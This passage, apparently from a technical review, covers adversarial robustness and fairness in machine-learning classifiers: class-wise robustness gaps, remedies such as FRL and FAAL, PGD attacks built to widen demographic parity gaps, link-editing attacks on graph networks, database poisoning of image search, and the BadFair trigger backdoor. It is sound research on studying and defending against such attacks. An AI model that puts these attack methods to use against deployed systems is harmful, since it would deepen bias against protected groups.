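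### Stronger training, wider gaps

A developer who wants more protection can increase the perturbation radius during training. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at several radii and attacked them all at 16/255. The figures below are robust accuracies for ResNet-50 under FGSM, a single-step gradient attack.

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average, all classes |
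|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Stronger training raised average robustness by 12 points but made cats and deer easier to attack. As in the two-class model, part of this gain came from sacrificing robustness on the hard classes.

Ma and colleagues mainly measured the gap by the variance of robust accuracy across classes, which increased with the training radius under every attack they tried. Variance can mislead when robust accuracy is very low, because classes can't differ much if the model fails on nearly everything. Average robust accuracy for a smaller network, ResNet-18, under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 3.5% to 22.5% as the training radius increased from 4/255 to 16/255. The standard deviation across classes rose from about 3 to 11 points, but it fell from about 0.9 to 0.5 as a fraction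 of the average. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) uses this fraction as one of its fairness measures, by which stronger training made this network fairer. The results for cats and deer are better evidence of harm because they show particular classes losing protection.

Ma and colleagues also proved that the variance grows with the training radius in a linear model. Hu and colleagues found errors in the proof of a related theorem, which states that adversarial training causes larger gaps than ordinary training when the two classes are equally spread out. The conclusion still follows, because the robust errors of the two classes are Φ(−*a* + *h*) and Φ(−*a* − *h*), where *a* doesn't depend on the training radius and *h* grows with it. But *h* is zero when the classes are equally common, so differences in difficulty must explain the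 gap in a balanced dataset such as CIFAR-10.

### Changing the weight or radius of each class

Xu and colleagues proposed *Fair Robust Learning* (FRL) to narrow the gaps. It starts from an adversarially trained network and repeats three steps:

1. Measure each class's natural error and boundary error on held-out images.
2. If a class exceeds the average by more than a set limit, give that error a larger weight in the loss, or increase the class's training radius.
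3. Continue training with the new settings.

They tested both adjustments separately and together on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 5 points:

| Training | Natural error, average | Natural error, worst class | Robust error, average | Robust error, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| FRL, new weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| FRL, new radii | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
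| FRL, both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Larger weights worked best for natural error but did little to reduce boundary error. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the boundary error of deer, that error fell but the natural error for deer rose. A larger radius reduced boundary error without this side effect, but raised average natural error by one or two points. With both adjustments, robust accuracy rose by 13 points for the worst class and also improved on average, so making the classes fairer did not require lowering average robustness. However, the network still missed its target, with the worst natural error 9.8 points above the average and the worst boundary error 8.8 points above.

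Later methods mostly adjust the same two quantities. Many of them fit the general form

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w\in W}\ \sum_c w_c\,\mathbb E_{x\mid c}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon_c}L(\theta,x+\delta,c)\Big],$$

where $w_c$ is the weight of class *c*, $\varepsilon_c$ is its training radius, and *W* is the set of permitted weightings. Adversarial training on balanced data keeps all the weights equal and uses one radius. If *W* contains every possible weighting, the training minimises the loss of the worst class alone.

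- **CFA** (2023), or class-wise calibrated training, changes the radius. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) explains that CFA trains a network from scratch and keeps adjusting each class's radius and regularisation according to its robust accuracy on held-out images.
- **WAT** (2023) changes the weights, using the Hedge algorithm. Hedge multiplies each weight by an exponential of that class's loss and then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two classes start with equal weights and have losses of 1.6 and 0.6, a step size of 0.5 multiplies the weights by 2.23 and 1.35, so the harder class's share rises from 50% to 62%.
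- **DAFA** (2024), or distance-aware training, changes both weights and radii, and uses the distances between classes to set them. In the experiments in *DAFA*, each adjustment raised worst-class accuracy on its own.
- **FAAL** (2024) comes from *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) and uses distributionally robust optimisation. It looks for the most damaging class weights within a limited distance of equal weights, and trains the network against those. The limit stops one difficult class from taking over the training.

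*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* criticises most earlier methods because they choose weights by rules of thumb. It instead optimises the weights together with the network's parameters.

Other remedies do not adjust the weights. Ma and colleagues add the variance of the class losses to the training objective as a penalty. On ResNet-18 with a training radius of 16/255, this cut the standard deviation across classes under PGD from 11.3 to 10.3 points and left average robust accuracy about the same. The effect was much smaller than FRL's. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) trains on targeted attacks, which push an image towards a chosen wrong class instead of any wrong class. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) balances the classes that attacks start from and the classes they lead to.

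### Measuring the worst class

Xu and colleagues evaluated FRL only with PGD, so its gains might shrink under AutoAttack. More recent work usually includes AutoAttack. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* used it to compare FAAL with CFA, WAT and ordinary adversarial training on the same type of network. FAAL had the best worst-class accuracy, with and without an attack, and lost less average robustness than the other fair methods.

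Even with a remedy, the worst class can have almost no protection. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, CFA's average accuracy under attack in the same comparison is 24.6%, but its worst-class accuracy is 2%. The test set has 100 images per class, so the network classified two images in that class correctly, and one more would have raised the score to 3%. For this reason, the 2025 study of soft labels reports accuracy on the worst tenth of CIFAR-100 classes instead of the worst one.

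Worst-class results also vary more than average results from one training run to the next. The *DAFA* experiments average results over the last five passes through the data in each of three runs, or 15 models in total. A difference of one or two points between methods means little without such averaging.

### Protected groups

Groups of people can differ in robustness before any adversarial training. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) measured how far correctly classified people are from the decision boundary. They define *robustness bias* as one group being significantly closer to the boundary than everyone else. A model with perfect accuracy can still have this bias if, for example, 70% of one group and 30% of another are close enough to the boundary for an attacker to change their classification.

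Researchers trained five standard image networks to predict age from the faces in UTKFace, a task they consider flawed. To estimate each face's distance from the decision boundary, they used two attacks that search for the smallest change that alters the prediction. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might find a smaller change. They also used randomised smoothing, which gives a lower bound for a smoothed version of the network. Faces labelled Black tended to be closer to the boundary in all five networks, and faces labelled Asian tended to be further away. The size of these differences varied by network.

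Nanda and colleagues checked the estimates using logistic regression, where they could calculate the distance exactly. The attack-based estimates matched the exact calculation on which side was more robust for 125 of 151 groups defined by class, sex or race, while the randomised smoothing estimates matched for 101. The attack-based results are therefore more reliable, though not for every group.

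All of these networks had ordinary training, so the study doesn't show how adversarial training changes the gaps. Developers still need to measure the gaps before adversarial training, and at more than one attack strength, because an attack that defeats the undefended model on every input would hide them, as it did in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

Sooksatra and Rivas made a before-and-after comparison on the Adult income data in 2021. According to Rivas and Frank, it showed that adversarial training could increase a measure of unfairness based on equalised odds. Rivas and Frank ran more detailed experiments on the same data, with sex as the protected attribute. The table gives the resulting gaps between men and women in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The attack is PGD with a radius of 0.3 standard deviations on the numerical features.

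| Model and training | Demographic parity gap, no attack | Demographic parity gap, attack | Equal-opportunity gap, no attack | Equal-opportunity gap, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, unconstrained | 19.0 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Small network, unconstrained | 18.6 | 24.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Small network, adversarial | 18.3 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 9.9 |

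Adversarial training barely changed the demographic parity gap on real inputs, and it prevented most of the increase under attack. But the equal-opportunity gap was larger after adversarial training in all four comparisons. The 2021 result was in the same direction, but this is weak evidence because most of the increases were smaller than the four or five points by which the gaps varied between runs. The training attack was also mild. Its ten small steps could move each feature by at most 0.1, so training at the full radius might have had a larger effect.

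It is unclear whether the class-level remedies would help here, because the same class-level result can narrow or widen the gap between groups. The bank's model is right about 76 borrowers who repaid and 84 who defaulted. Suppose a class-level remedy makes both numbers 80 by approving four more people of each kind. If all eight belong to group 1, both groups end up with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, so the model satisfies equalised odds exactly. If all eight belong to group 0, its true-positive rate rises to 87% while group 1's stays at 70%, and the equal-opportunity gap grows from 10 to 17 points.

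Researchers often overlook this distinction between classes and groups. For example, Duddu and colleagues list CFA, WAT and DAFA among the work that combines group fairness with adversarial robustness, although all three methods work on output classes.

A developer could assign the weights and radii to protected groups instead of classes, since FRL only needs the training data divided into groups. But improving accuracy for a protected group would be harder. A model can always reduce its errors on cats by predicting "cat" more often, and extra weight on cats encourages this. In lending, a protected group contains both people who repay and people who default, so approving more of its members corrects some errors and creates others. Extra weight helps such a group only if the model can learn to distinguish those who repay from those who default more accurately under attack. There appears to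 be no direct test of this, as the experiments with FRL, DAFA and FAAL all use image classes.

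## Test-time attacks aimed at group parity

In an ordinary evasion attack, the attacker perturbs inputs to make a model's predictions wrong. An attacker can also perturb inputs to make a model treat two groups differently, which need not reduce its accuracy. Chai and Wang suggest that an attacker might do this to damage trust in the model or to profit from decisions biased against a group.

Suppose an attacker alters applications to the bank and changes 20 decisions. In group 0, the model approves 12 more people, of whom six will repay and six will default. In group 1, it refuses eight more people, of whom four would have repaid and four would have defaulted. The new errors and the corrections cancel out, so the model's accuracy is still 80% in each group. Accuracy parity therefore holds, and a bank that monitored only accuracy in each group wouldn't notice the attack. But the approval rate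 rises from 56% to 68% in group 0 and falls from 36% to 28% in group 1, which doubles the demographic parity gap to 40 points.

### The attack

PGD needs a quantity that it can increase by following a gradient. Chai and Wang use the gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities:

$$L_{par}=\left|\frac{1}{N_{adv}}\sum_{i\in adv}f(x_i)-\frac{1}{N_{dis}}\sum_{i\in dis}f(x_i)\right| .$$

Here *f* is the predicted probability of the positive outcome, "adv" is the advantaged group, meaning the one with the higher average, and "dis" is the other group. This is the size of the gap *q*(θ) that a demographic-parity constraint keeps small during training. The attack substitutes it for the classification loss in the usual PGD step:

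$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L_{par}\right).$$

An advantaged person's input affects $L_{par}$ only through the term $f(x)/N_{adv}$, so the gradient with respect to that input is $\nabla f(x)/N_{adv}$. For a disadvantaged person, it is $-\nabla f(x)/N_{dis}$. Taking the sign removes the group sizes, so the attack moves inputs in the advantaged group by $+\alpha\operatorname{sign}\nabla f$, which raises their scores, and inputs in the disadvantaged group by $-\alpha\operatorname{sign}\nabla f$, which lowers them.

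In the toy bank model, the attack applies to group 0 applicants the same steps that raised the defaulter's score from −0.4 to +0.35 in the earlier PGD example. It applies the opposite steps to group 1 applicants, so one who started at +0.4 ends at −0.35 and loses the loan.

The attacker has to know each applicant's group, but not whether the applicant will repay. For an accuracy attack, the attacker has to know about repayment rather than group, which is harder for a new loan because the outcome hasn't happened yet. To get the full effect, an attacker targeting parity also has to control inputs from both groups. Someone who handles many applications could do this, but not an applicant who improves only their own form.

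When a model has exact parity, the absolute value of the gap between groups has no gradient, so the attacker can choose which group to advantage. Even when the gap is small but not zero, the attack may produce a larger final disparity by reversing the gap than by widening it, so a careful test of a fair model should run the attack in both directions.

Chai and colleagues presented this work at the ICML conference in 2025 under a new title, with two more authors and the same central claims. The theorems and measurements below are from the 2023 version.

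### Other fairness criteria

For equalised odds, Chai and Wang compute the same kind of gap separately among people with positive and negative outcomes, then add the two gaps. They argue that attacks on the two criteria are closely connected, and the word "equivalence" appears in the 2025 abstract. The equivalence holds for an attack that succeeds completely. If the bank approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1, the true-positive and false-positive gaps are both 100 points.

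Outside that extreme case, the connection is weak. A perfect classifier for the bank has no equalised-odds gap but has a demographic parity gap of 20 points. Conversely, if an attack made every decision in group 0 wrong and every decision in group 1 right, the equalised-odds gap would be as large as possible, but the bank would satisfy demographic parity by approving 40% of each group. A defence should therefore be tested against an attack on the criterion that the bank has promised to meet.

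### Where parity and accuracy attacks agree

A two-class model has a single score, so each attack can only push a person's score up or down. An accuracy attack lowers the scores of people who will repay and raises the scores of people who will default. A parity attack looks only at the group. Combining the two rules gives eight subgroups, with the bank's 200 borrowers as an example:

| Subgroup | Borrowers | Parity attack | Accuracy attack | Directions | Decision if the parity attack succeeds |
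|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, true positive | 48 | up | down | opposed | still approved |
| Advantaged, false negative | 12 | up | down | opposed | approved, error corrected |
| Advantaged, false positive | 8 | up | up | same | still approved |
| Advantaged, true negative | 32 | up | up | same | approved, new error |
| Disadvantaged, true positive | 28 | down | down | same | refused, new error |
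| Disadvantaged, false negative | 12 | down | down | same | still refused |
| Disadvantaged, false positive | 8 | down | up | opposed | refused, error corrected |
| Disadvantaged, true negative | 52 | down | up | opposed | still refused |

The two attacks have the same target prediction for 80 borrowers, who are the advantaged people who will default and the disadvantaged people who will repay. They have opposite targets for the other 120. A parity attack that succeeds on everyone creates 60 new errors and corrects 20, so accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. An accuracy attack that succeeds on everyone reduces accuracy to zero but satisfies equalised odds, because both groups then have a true-positive rate of 0% and a false-positive rate of 100%.

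Rivas and Frank found that a partial accuracy attack can widen a parity gap as a side effect in models without adversarial training. An attack designed to widen the gap should widen it at least as much at the same radius, if the attacker optimises the attack well.

### How protection carries over

Adversarial training against accuracy attacks directly protects the four subgroups on which the attacks agree. For the other four, Chai and Wang compare each person with a similar person in the other group. Both of their theorems assume that the gradient of the score is smooth, meaning that the gradients at two inputs a distance *d* apart differ by at most *Kd* for some constant *K*.

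One theorem derives protection of accuracy from protection of parity. Take an advantaged person whom the model correctly approves, and a correctly approved counterpart in the disadvantaged group. For the counterpart, the two attacks are identical. If the parity attack can change the counterpart's probability by ξ, an accuracy attack can change the advantaged person's probability by at most

$$\xi+\sqrt n\,\alpha K\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t ,$$

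where *n* is the number of features, *T* is the number of steps and $d_t$ is the distance between the two perturbed inputs at step *t*. The best counterpart is the one that makes this total smallest. A similar bound covers correctly refused people in the disadvantaged group.

The toy bank model has two features, and *K* is about 0.31 if a standard logistic function turns its scores into probabilities. Suppose three steps of 0.1 can lower a disadvantaged borrower's probability by 17 points, from 73% to 56%. For an advantaged borrower at a distance of 0.5, the second term adds 0.3 × √2 × 0.31 × 0.5, or about 7 points, so an accuracy attack can lower that borrower's probability by at most about 24 points.

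The other theorem goes from accuracy to parity and concerns people whom the model wrongly refuses. Let *D* be the change in a person's logarithmic loss under the parity attack, *x* an advantaged person and *x′* a disadvantaged counterpart. Then

$$|D(x)-D(x')|\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{\sqrt n\,\alpha K d_t}{f(x_t)}+\left|\frac1{f(x_t)}-\frac1{f(x'_t)}\right|\delta_t\right],$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change in the counterpart's probability under an accuracy attack at step *t*. Adversarial training reduces $\delta_t$, and it also reduces *D*(*x′*) because the two attacks coincide for the counterpart. The advantaged person's score then can't move much either, provided that the first term is small.

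That term is often large because it has the person's predicted probability in the denominator. For a refused applicant, a probability of 2% multiplies the term by 50. Both bounds also grow with the number of features and with the distance to the counterpart. A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 input values, whose square root is about 111. With a total movement of 0.1 per value, the first theorem adds roughly 11*Kd* to the bound. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is useless unless *Kd* is below 0.09. Photographs of different people are usually far apart, and a small dataset, or one where the groups have very different incomes, may contain no close counterpart at all. The proofs also treat each step as linear, so the bounds are approximate for steps of realistic size.

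Even so, the conclusion may hold in more cases than the bounds cover. The first step of either attack changes a given person's score by about the same amount, α times the sum of the absolute gradient values, though possibly in opposite directions. A model whose scores vary little around that person resists both attacks, whether or not the person has a counterpart.

### Fair adversarial training

Chai and Wang combine the two defences by training on inputs that an accuracy attack has perturbed while also applying a fairness method:

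$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_i L\big(f(x_i^{acc}),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{fair}\le\gamma .$$

They tested three versions, which edit the labels before training, add a relaxed equalised-odds constraint during training, or adjust each group's decision thresholds afterwards. The basic justification is that, under attack, the gap between the groups' average scores is at most the original gap plus the average amounts by which the attack can move each group's scores. If the original gap is 5 points and an attack can move the averages by 3 and 4 points, the gap can't exceed 12 points. The fairness method keeps the original gap small, and adversarial training limits how far the attack can move the averages. This bound applies only to average scores, so the gap in decisions may be larger.

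The experiments used small neural networks on four datasets. The protected attribute was race for Adult and COMPAS (records of criminal defendants), sex for German Credit, and age for CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs from which the network predicted sex.

On CelebA, an attack with a radius of 0.1 increased the gap in true-positive rates between younger and older people from 3 points to 86. Networks trained with fairness methods but without adversarial training started with smaller gaps on all four datasets, but these gaps grew sharply under attack. Ordinary adversarial training slowed the growth, and adding any of the three fairness methods slowed it further. With adversarial training and a fairness method combined, the CelebA gap at the same radius was between 12 and 15 points.

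The combination withstood the parity attack much better on some datasets than on others. The table gives the range of demographic parity gaps under this attack, in percentage points, across the three versions of fair adversarial training.

| Dataset | Training radius | No attack | Attack radius 0.1 | Attack radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.2 | 5 | 6–7 | 6–9 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 4–7 | 11–16 | 44–47 |
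| German Credit | 0.01 | 2–12 | 14–17 | 67–71 |
| COMPAS | 0.005 | 5–13 | 36–57 | 84–86 |

The training radii explain much of this. Chai and Wang chose the largest radius at which training still converged, which was very small for COMPAS and German Credit. An attack radius of 0.1 is half the training radius for Adult but 20 times the training radius for COMPAS, where no defence could be expected to hold. The combination works where adversarial training works, and adversarial training barely worked on COMPAS. Even at an attack radius of 0.01, only twice the training radius, the gap had already more than doubled in every version.

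The small demographic parity gap on Adult is partly due to how few positive predictions the networks make. Before any attack, they identified only about a quarter of high earners in either group. At a radius of 0.5, the demographic parity gap was still below 9 points, but only 7% to 9% of Black high earners received a positive prediction. The gap in true-positive rates between white and Black people had grown from at most 3 points to between 11 and 13, so the defence would not count as successful under equal opportunity.

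The word "advantaged" here only means that a group receives more positive predictions. On COMPAS, the attack pushed Black defendants towards the positive prediction and white defendants away from it. If a positive prediction means that the defendant will reoffend, the attack harms Black defendants, even though they count as advantaged under this definition.

Chai and Wang also tested the reverse, training a network on parity attacks and then attacking its accuracy. On Adult, it resisted these attacks much better than an ordinary network, as the first theorem suggests. All of these results come from PGD, so a different type of attack would help rule out gradient masking, which can hide a parity gap as easily as it hides errors.

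These findings are compatible with *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*. Tran and colleagues counted correct decisions that an attack could overturn, whereas Chai and Wang measured how far the group gap grows, and their protection comes from adversarial training. Both effects can occur in the same model. A fairness constraint may move the decision boundary into a crowded region, leaving more people within reach of either attack, and adversarial training may then make their scores harder to move. The boundary shift might also help explain why the fair networks without adversarial training lost their parity so quickly.

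### Attacks on graphs

A graph neural network can judge people by their links to others, such as connections on a social network, as well as by their own attributes. An attacker can therefore influence its decisions by adding or deleting links. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that widens the demographic parity gap in this way. The attack limits both the number of links it changes and the change in the model's loss on the training data, because a sudden drop in accuracy would alert the model's owner.

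The attacker can't see the model and doesn't know which fairness method it uses, so the attacker trains a substitute. The substitute's fairness penalty is the total difference between the two groups' score distributions. This difference is an upper bound on the demographic parity gap and another common fairness loss. Under an extra condition, it also bounds a third. A substitute with a small penalty therefore resembles models trained with any of them. The attack then tests changes to individual links, keeps the one that widens the gap most, and repeats. It doesn't follow gradients, which can be misleading when a link is either present or absent. In tests on three datasets and four types of fair model, the attack widened the gaps with little effect on accuracy.

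Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a defence with a mathematical guarantee in *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*. It adds random noise to the attributes and links of the people whom an attacker might control, and measures how often the group gap stays below a chosen limit. If that happens with probability *p* > ½ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no attribute change of total length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the majority verdict that the gap is acceptable. A separate calculation covers changes to links. The defence works with an existing network without retraining.

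With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.64, but all the people under the attacker's control share this radius. If there are 100 of them and the attacker changes each by the same amount, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.064 per person. The guarantee applies only to the version with added noise, so a bank that kept using the original network without noise would not have it.

### Image search and hidden triggers

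An attacker can make a fair ranking system fail by causing it to misidentify who belongs to which group. *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes such an attack on a search engine that balances its results by demographic group. A photograph of a light-skinned man can be perturbed so that the engine classifies him as dark-skinned and ranks the photograph higher to balance the results. The attacker needs no access to the ranking model or its training data. The attack targets the fairness mechanism, and the perturbation would achieve little without it.

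*Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval* (Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds a few malicious images to the database being searched, without changing the existing ones. A search for "female CEO of an industry" can then return pictures of men who are plausible CEOs. The attack worked even on models that developers had fine-tuned to reduce gender or racial bias. Compressing the images as JPEGs weakened the attack but did not remove the disparity. The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the system, so the results represent a worst case.

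An audit may also miss an attack. In *BadFair* (2024), the attacker alters the model during training so that it is unfair only when an input contains a trigger. On clean data, the model's accuracy and group gaps resemble those of an untouched model. An auditor would have to test perturbed inputs too, and even then might not find the trigger.

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, turned a deployed explicit-content classifier into a classifier of demographic groups without access to its training. They searched for image transformations to which the classifier responded differently depending on the demographic group of the face, and used those differences to predict the group. They wanted to extract a hidden ability rather than widen a parity gap, but an attacker without access to gradients could search for disparities in a similar way.

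Other attacks search for cases where a model treats similar people differently. *RobustFair* (2023) uses gradients to find input changes that make a prediction wrong or make the predictions for two similar people diverge. *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2024) does this for text by replacing words while preserving the meaning, and reports that a model can pass the test for one of these failures but not the other. Either failure may not show up in group averages, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

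A model's operator can apply the same technique in reverse to reduce disparity. *Fairness-aware Adversarial Perturbation Towards Bias Mitigation for Deployed Deep Models* (2022) proposes perturbing images before they reach a deployed classifier so that its predictions depend less on the protected attribute. This avoids retraining but relies on the model being sensitive to small perturbations, which adversarial training tries to prevent.

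## Adding a parity constraint to adversarial training

On the Adult income data, adversarial training kept attacks from widening the demographic parity gap by much, but a gap of about 18 points remained even without an attack. A developer who wants a smaller gap has to build that goal into the training objective. Chai and colleagues added a fairness term with a fixed weight, as did the image experiments in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. Rivas and Frank set a limit on the gap, which they call a budget, and the training procedure determines how much weight the limit needs.

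### The training loop

The procedure goes through the training data in batches of 32 people. For each batch it takes four steps:

1. Run PGD on every input against the current model, to increase the ordinary classification loss.
2. Compute the average loss on the perturbed inputs, $L_{adv}$.
3. Compute *q*, the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities on the same perturbed inputs. The excess over the budget is $g=q^2-\tau$.
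4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce

$$J=L_{adv}+\lambda g+\frac{\mu}{2}\max(g,0)^2 .$$

If a batch contains only men or only women, there is no gap to measure and the last step uses $L_{adv}$ alone.

The multiplier λ starts at 0 and the penalty strength μ at 1. After each pass through the data, the procedure attacks the whole training set again, recalculates *g* and adds it to λ, which can't fall below zero. It also doubles μ if the gap still exceeds the budget and the excess is more than a quarter of its previous size.

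Together, the two terms put a weight of $\lambda+\mu\max(g,0)$ on the squared gap. Suppose the budget is 0.015 and the gap is 18 points, so *g* = 0.0324 − 0.015 = 0.0174. The weight in the first pass is only 0.017, which hardly affects training. If the gap stayed at 18 points for ten passes, λ would reach 0.17 and μ 512, giving a weight of about 9. Once the gap falls below √0.015, or 12.2 points, the penalty disappears and λ starts to decline.

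The last pass does not necessarily produce the best model, so the procedure also attacks a separate validation set after every pass. It keeps the model with the lowest validation loss among those whose validation gap is within the budget. All 30 constrained runs produced at least one model within the budget. However, 27 of them stopped only because they reached the maximum of 40 passes, so longer training might have changed the results.

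### A budget compared with a fixed weight

With a fixed weight *w*, the developer minimises $L_{adv}+wq^2$, and the same weight can give different gaps on different data. Suppose a model has a natural gap of 0.18, and reducing the gap to *q* raises its loss by $\tfrac{c}{2}(0.18-q)^2$, where *c* measures how costly parity is. The best gap is then

$$q=\frac{0.18\,c}{c+2w}.$$

With *w* = 1, the gap is 9 points if *c* is 2 and 14.4 points if *c* is 8. A budget of 0.09² = 0.0081 gives a gap of 9 points in both cases, because the weight rises to 4 when *c* is 8, where parity reduces accuracy more. With a budget, the developer no longer has to guess the weight, but can't tell in advance how much accuracy the model will lose.

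The budget covers only average probabilities under an accuracy attack, so it guarantees nothing about the gap in decisions or about an attack designed to widen that gap.

### Results on income data

Rivas and Frank tested the budget in the same experiments on Adult that compared ordinary and adversarial training. The models, a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, using 45,222 records. Training used each person's sex to measure the gap, but the models did not receive it as an input. Each of the three runs had a different data split and starting parameters. The test attack, again with a radius of 0.3 standard deviations, could change six numerical features but not categories such as occupation.

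They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners. Most people in the data are low earners, so a model that predicted "low earner" for everyone would have a high ordinary accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The constrained models in the table use the budget of 0.015.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, attack | Demographic parity gap, no attack | Demographic parity gap, attack |
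|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, unconstrained | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with budget | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Small network, unconstrained | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Small network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| Small network, adversarial with budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 |

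The budget roughly halved the gap, with and without an attack. Compared with adversarial training alone, it lowered the logistic regression's balanced accuracy by 4.9 points on real inputs and 4.6 under attack, and the network's by 3.2 and 3.1. Both models were still more accurate under attack than versions trained with neither the budget nor adversarial training.

The constraint did not undo the protection from adversarial training. The attack lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for the constrained logistic regression and 2.1 points for the unconstrained one, so the constrained model's lower accuracy under attack comes from mistakes it already made on unmodified inputs. It is harder to judge whether the combination is effective in the sense of Duddu and colleagues, because accuracy under attack is a few points below what adversarial training achieves alone, and there is no model with only the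 fairness constraint to show what parity gap the constraint would achieve alone.

Protection did shift slightly between the groups. Cresswell warns that a fairness intervention can make an underrepresented group easier to attack by giving it more influence over the model. When Rivas and Frank added the budget to the logistic regression, the share of correct predictions that the attack could overturn rose from 0.7% to 1.1% for women and fell from 3.3% to 2.4% for men. In the network, the share for women stayed at 1.6%. The results match Cresswell's warning in one of the two models, and women were still harder to attack than men in that model.

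Stricter budgets cost more. These are the results under attack for all five, with a positive equal-opportunity gap meaning that high-earning men are more likely than high-earning women to get a positive prediction:

| Budget τ | Allowed gap in average probability | Logistic: balanced accuracy | Logistic: parity gap | Logistic: equal-opportunity gap | Network: balanced accuracy | Network: parity gap | Network: equal-opportunity gap |
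|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 15.8 | 70.7% | 15.4 | +9.8 | 73.1% | 14.8 | +1.8 |
| 0.020 | 14.1 | 69.2% | 11.9 | +3.0 | 72.1% | 12.2 | −3.3 |
| 0.015 | 12.2 | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |
| 0.010 | 10.0 | 65.3% | 6.3 | −8.1 | 69.9% | 7.3 | −14.3 |
| 0.005 | 7.1 | 59.0% | 0.3 | −19.9 | 67.0% | 2.9 | −22.5 |

At the strictest budget, the logistic regression nearly reaches demographic parity, but its balanced accuracy is 59.0%, compared with 64.1% for the unconstrained model. At that point, adversarial training gives the regression no gain in accuracy under attack, while the network still has a margin of about four points.

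Much of this loss seems to come from the decision threshold. Rivas and Frank also measured how often a model scores a random high earner above a random low earner. For the logistic regression under attack, this figure was 86% with adversarial training alone and 84% at the strictest budget. The constrained model ranks people almost as well as the unconstrained one but probably gives too few of them a probability above one half. The experiments kept the threshold at one half. Lowering it might recover some balanced accuracy but would also change the parity gap.

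### Why the equal-opportunity gap reverses

The reversal in the table follows from the identity that splits the demographic parity gap into three parts. Everyone with a positive prediction is either a true positive or a false positive, so the rate of positive predictions in group *a* is

$$\pi_a\text{TPR}_a+(1-\pi_a)\text{FPR}_a ,$$

where $\pi_a$ is the group's share of high earners. To get the gap, subtract group 1's rate from group 0's. Then add and subtract $\pi_0\text{TPR}_1+(1-\pi_0)\text{FPR}_1$, the rate that group 1 would have with group 0's share of high earners. Comparing group 0 with this hypothetical rate gives the parts due to true-positive and false-positive rates:

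$$\pi_0(\text{TPR}_0-\text{TPR}_1)+(1-\pi_0)(\text{FPR}_0-\text{FPR}_1).$$

Comparing the hypothetical rate with group 1's actual rate gives the remaining part, $(\pi_0-\pi_1)(\text{TPR}_1-\text{FPR}_1)$.

In the experiments group 0 is men and group 1 is women. The published rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women are high earners. For the logistic regression on real inputs, the parity gap breaks down as follows, in percentage points and with small differences due to rounding:

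| Source of the gap | Adversarial training | With a budget of 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rates | 5.4 | −0.9 |
| False-positive rates | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Shares of high earners | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Total | 18.5 | 9.1 |

The constraint removed almost all of the gap that came from treating similar earners differently. Most of the remaining gap comes from the difference between men and women in the share of high earners, which training can't change. A model that satisfied equalised odds exactly, and distinguished high earners from low earners about as well as this one, would still have a demographic parity gap of about 8 points. A model can only get below that by favouring women in its true-positive or false-positive rates, or by becoming worse at distinguishing high earners, so the stricter budgets work against equalised odds.

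At a budget of 0.015, the true-positive rate fell by 15.75 points for men and rose by 4.54 points for women. After averaging and rounding, this moved the equal-opportunity gap by 20.30 points, from 17.32 points in men's favour to 2.97 in women's. In the network, the gap moved by 17.43 points, from 8.74 in men's favour to 8.70 in women's.

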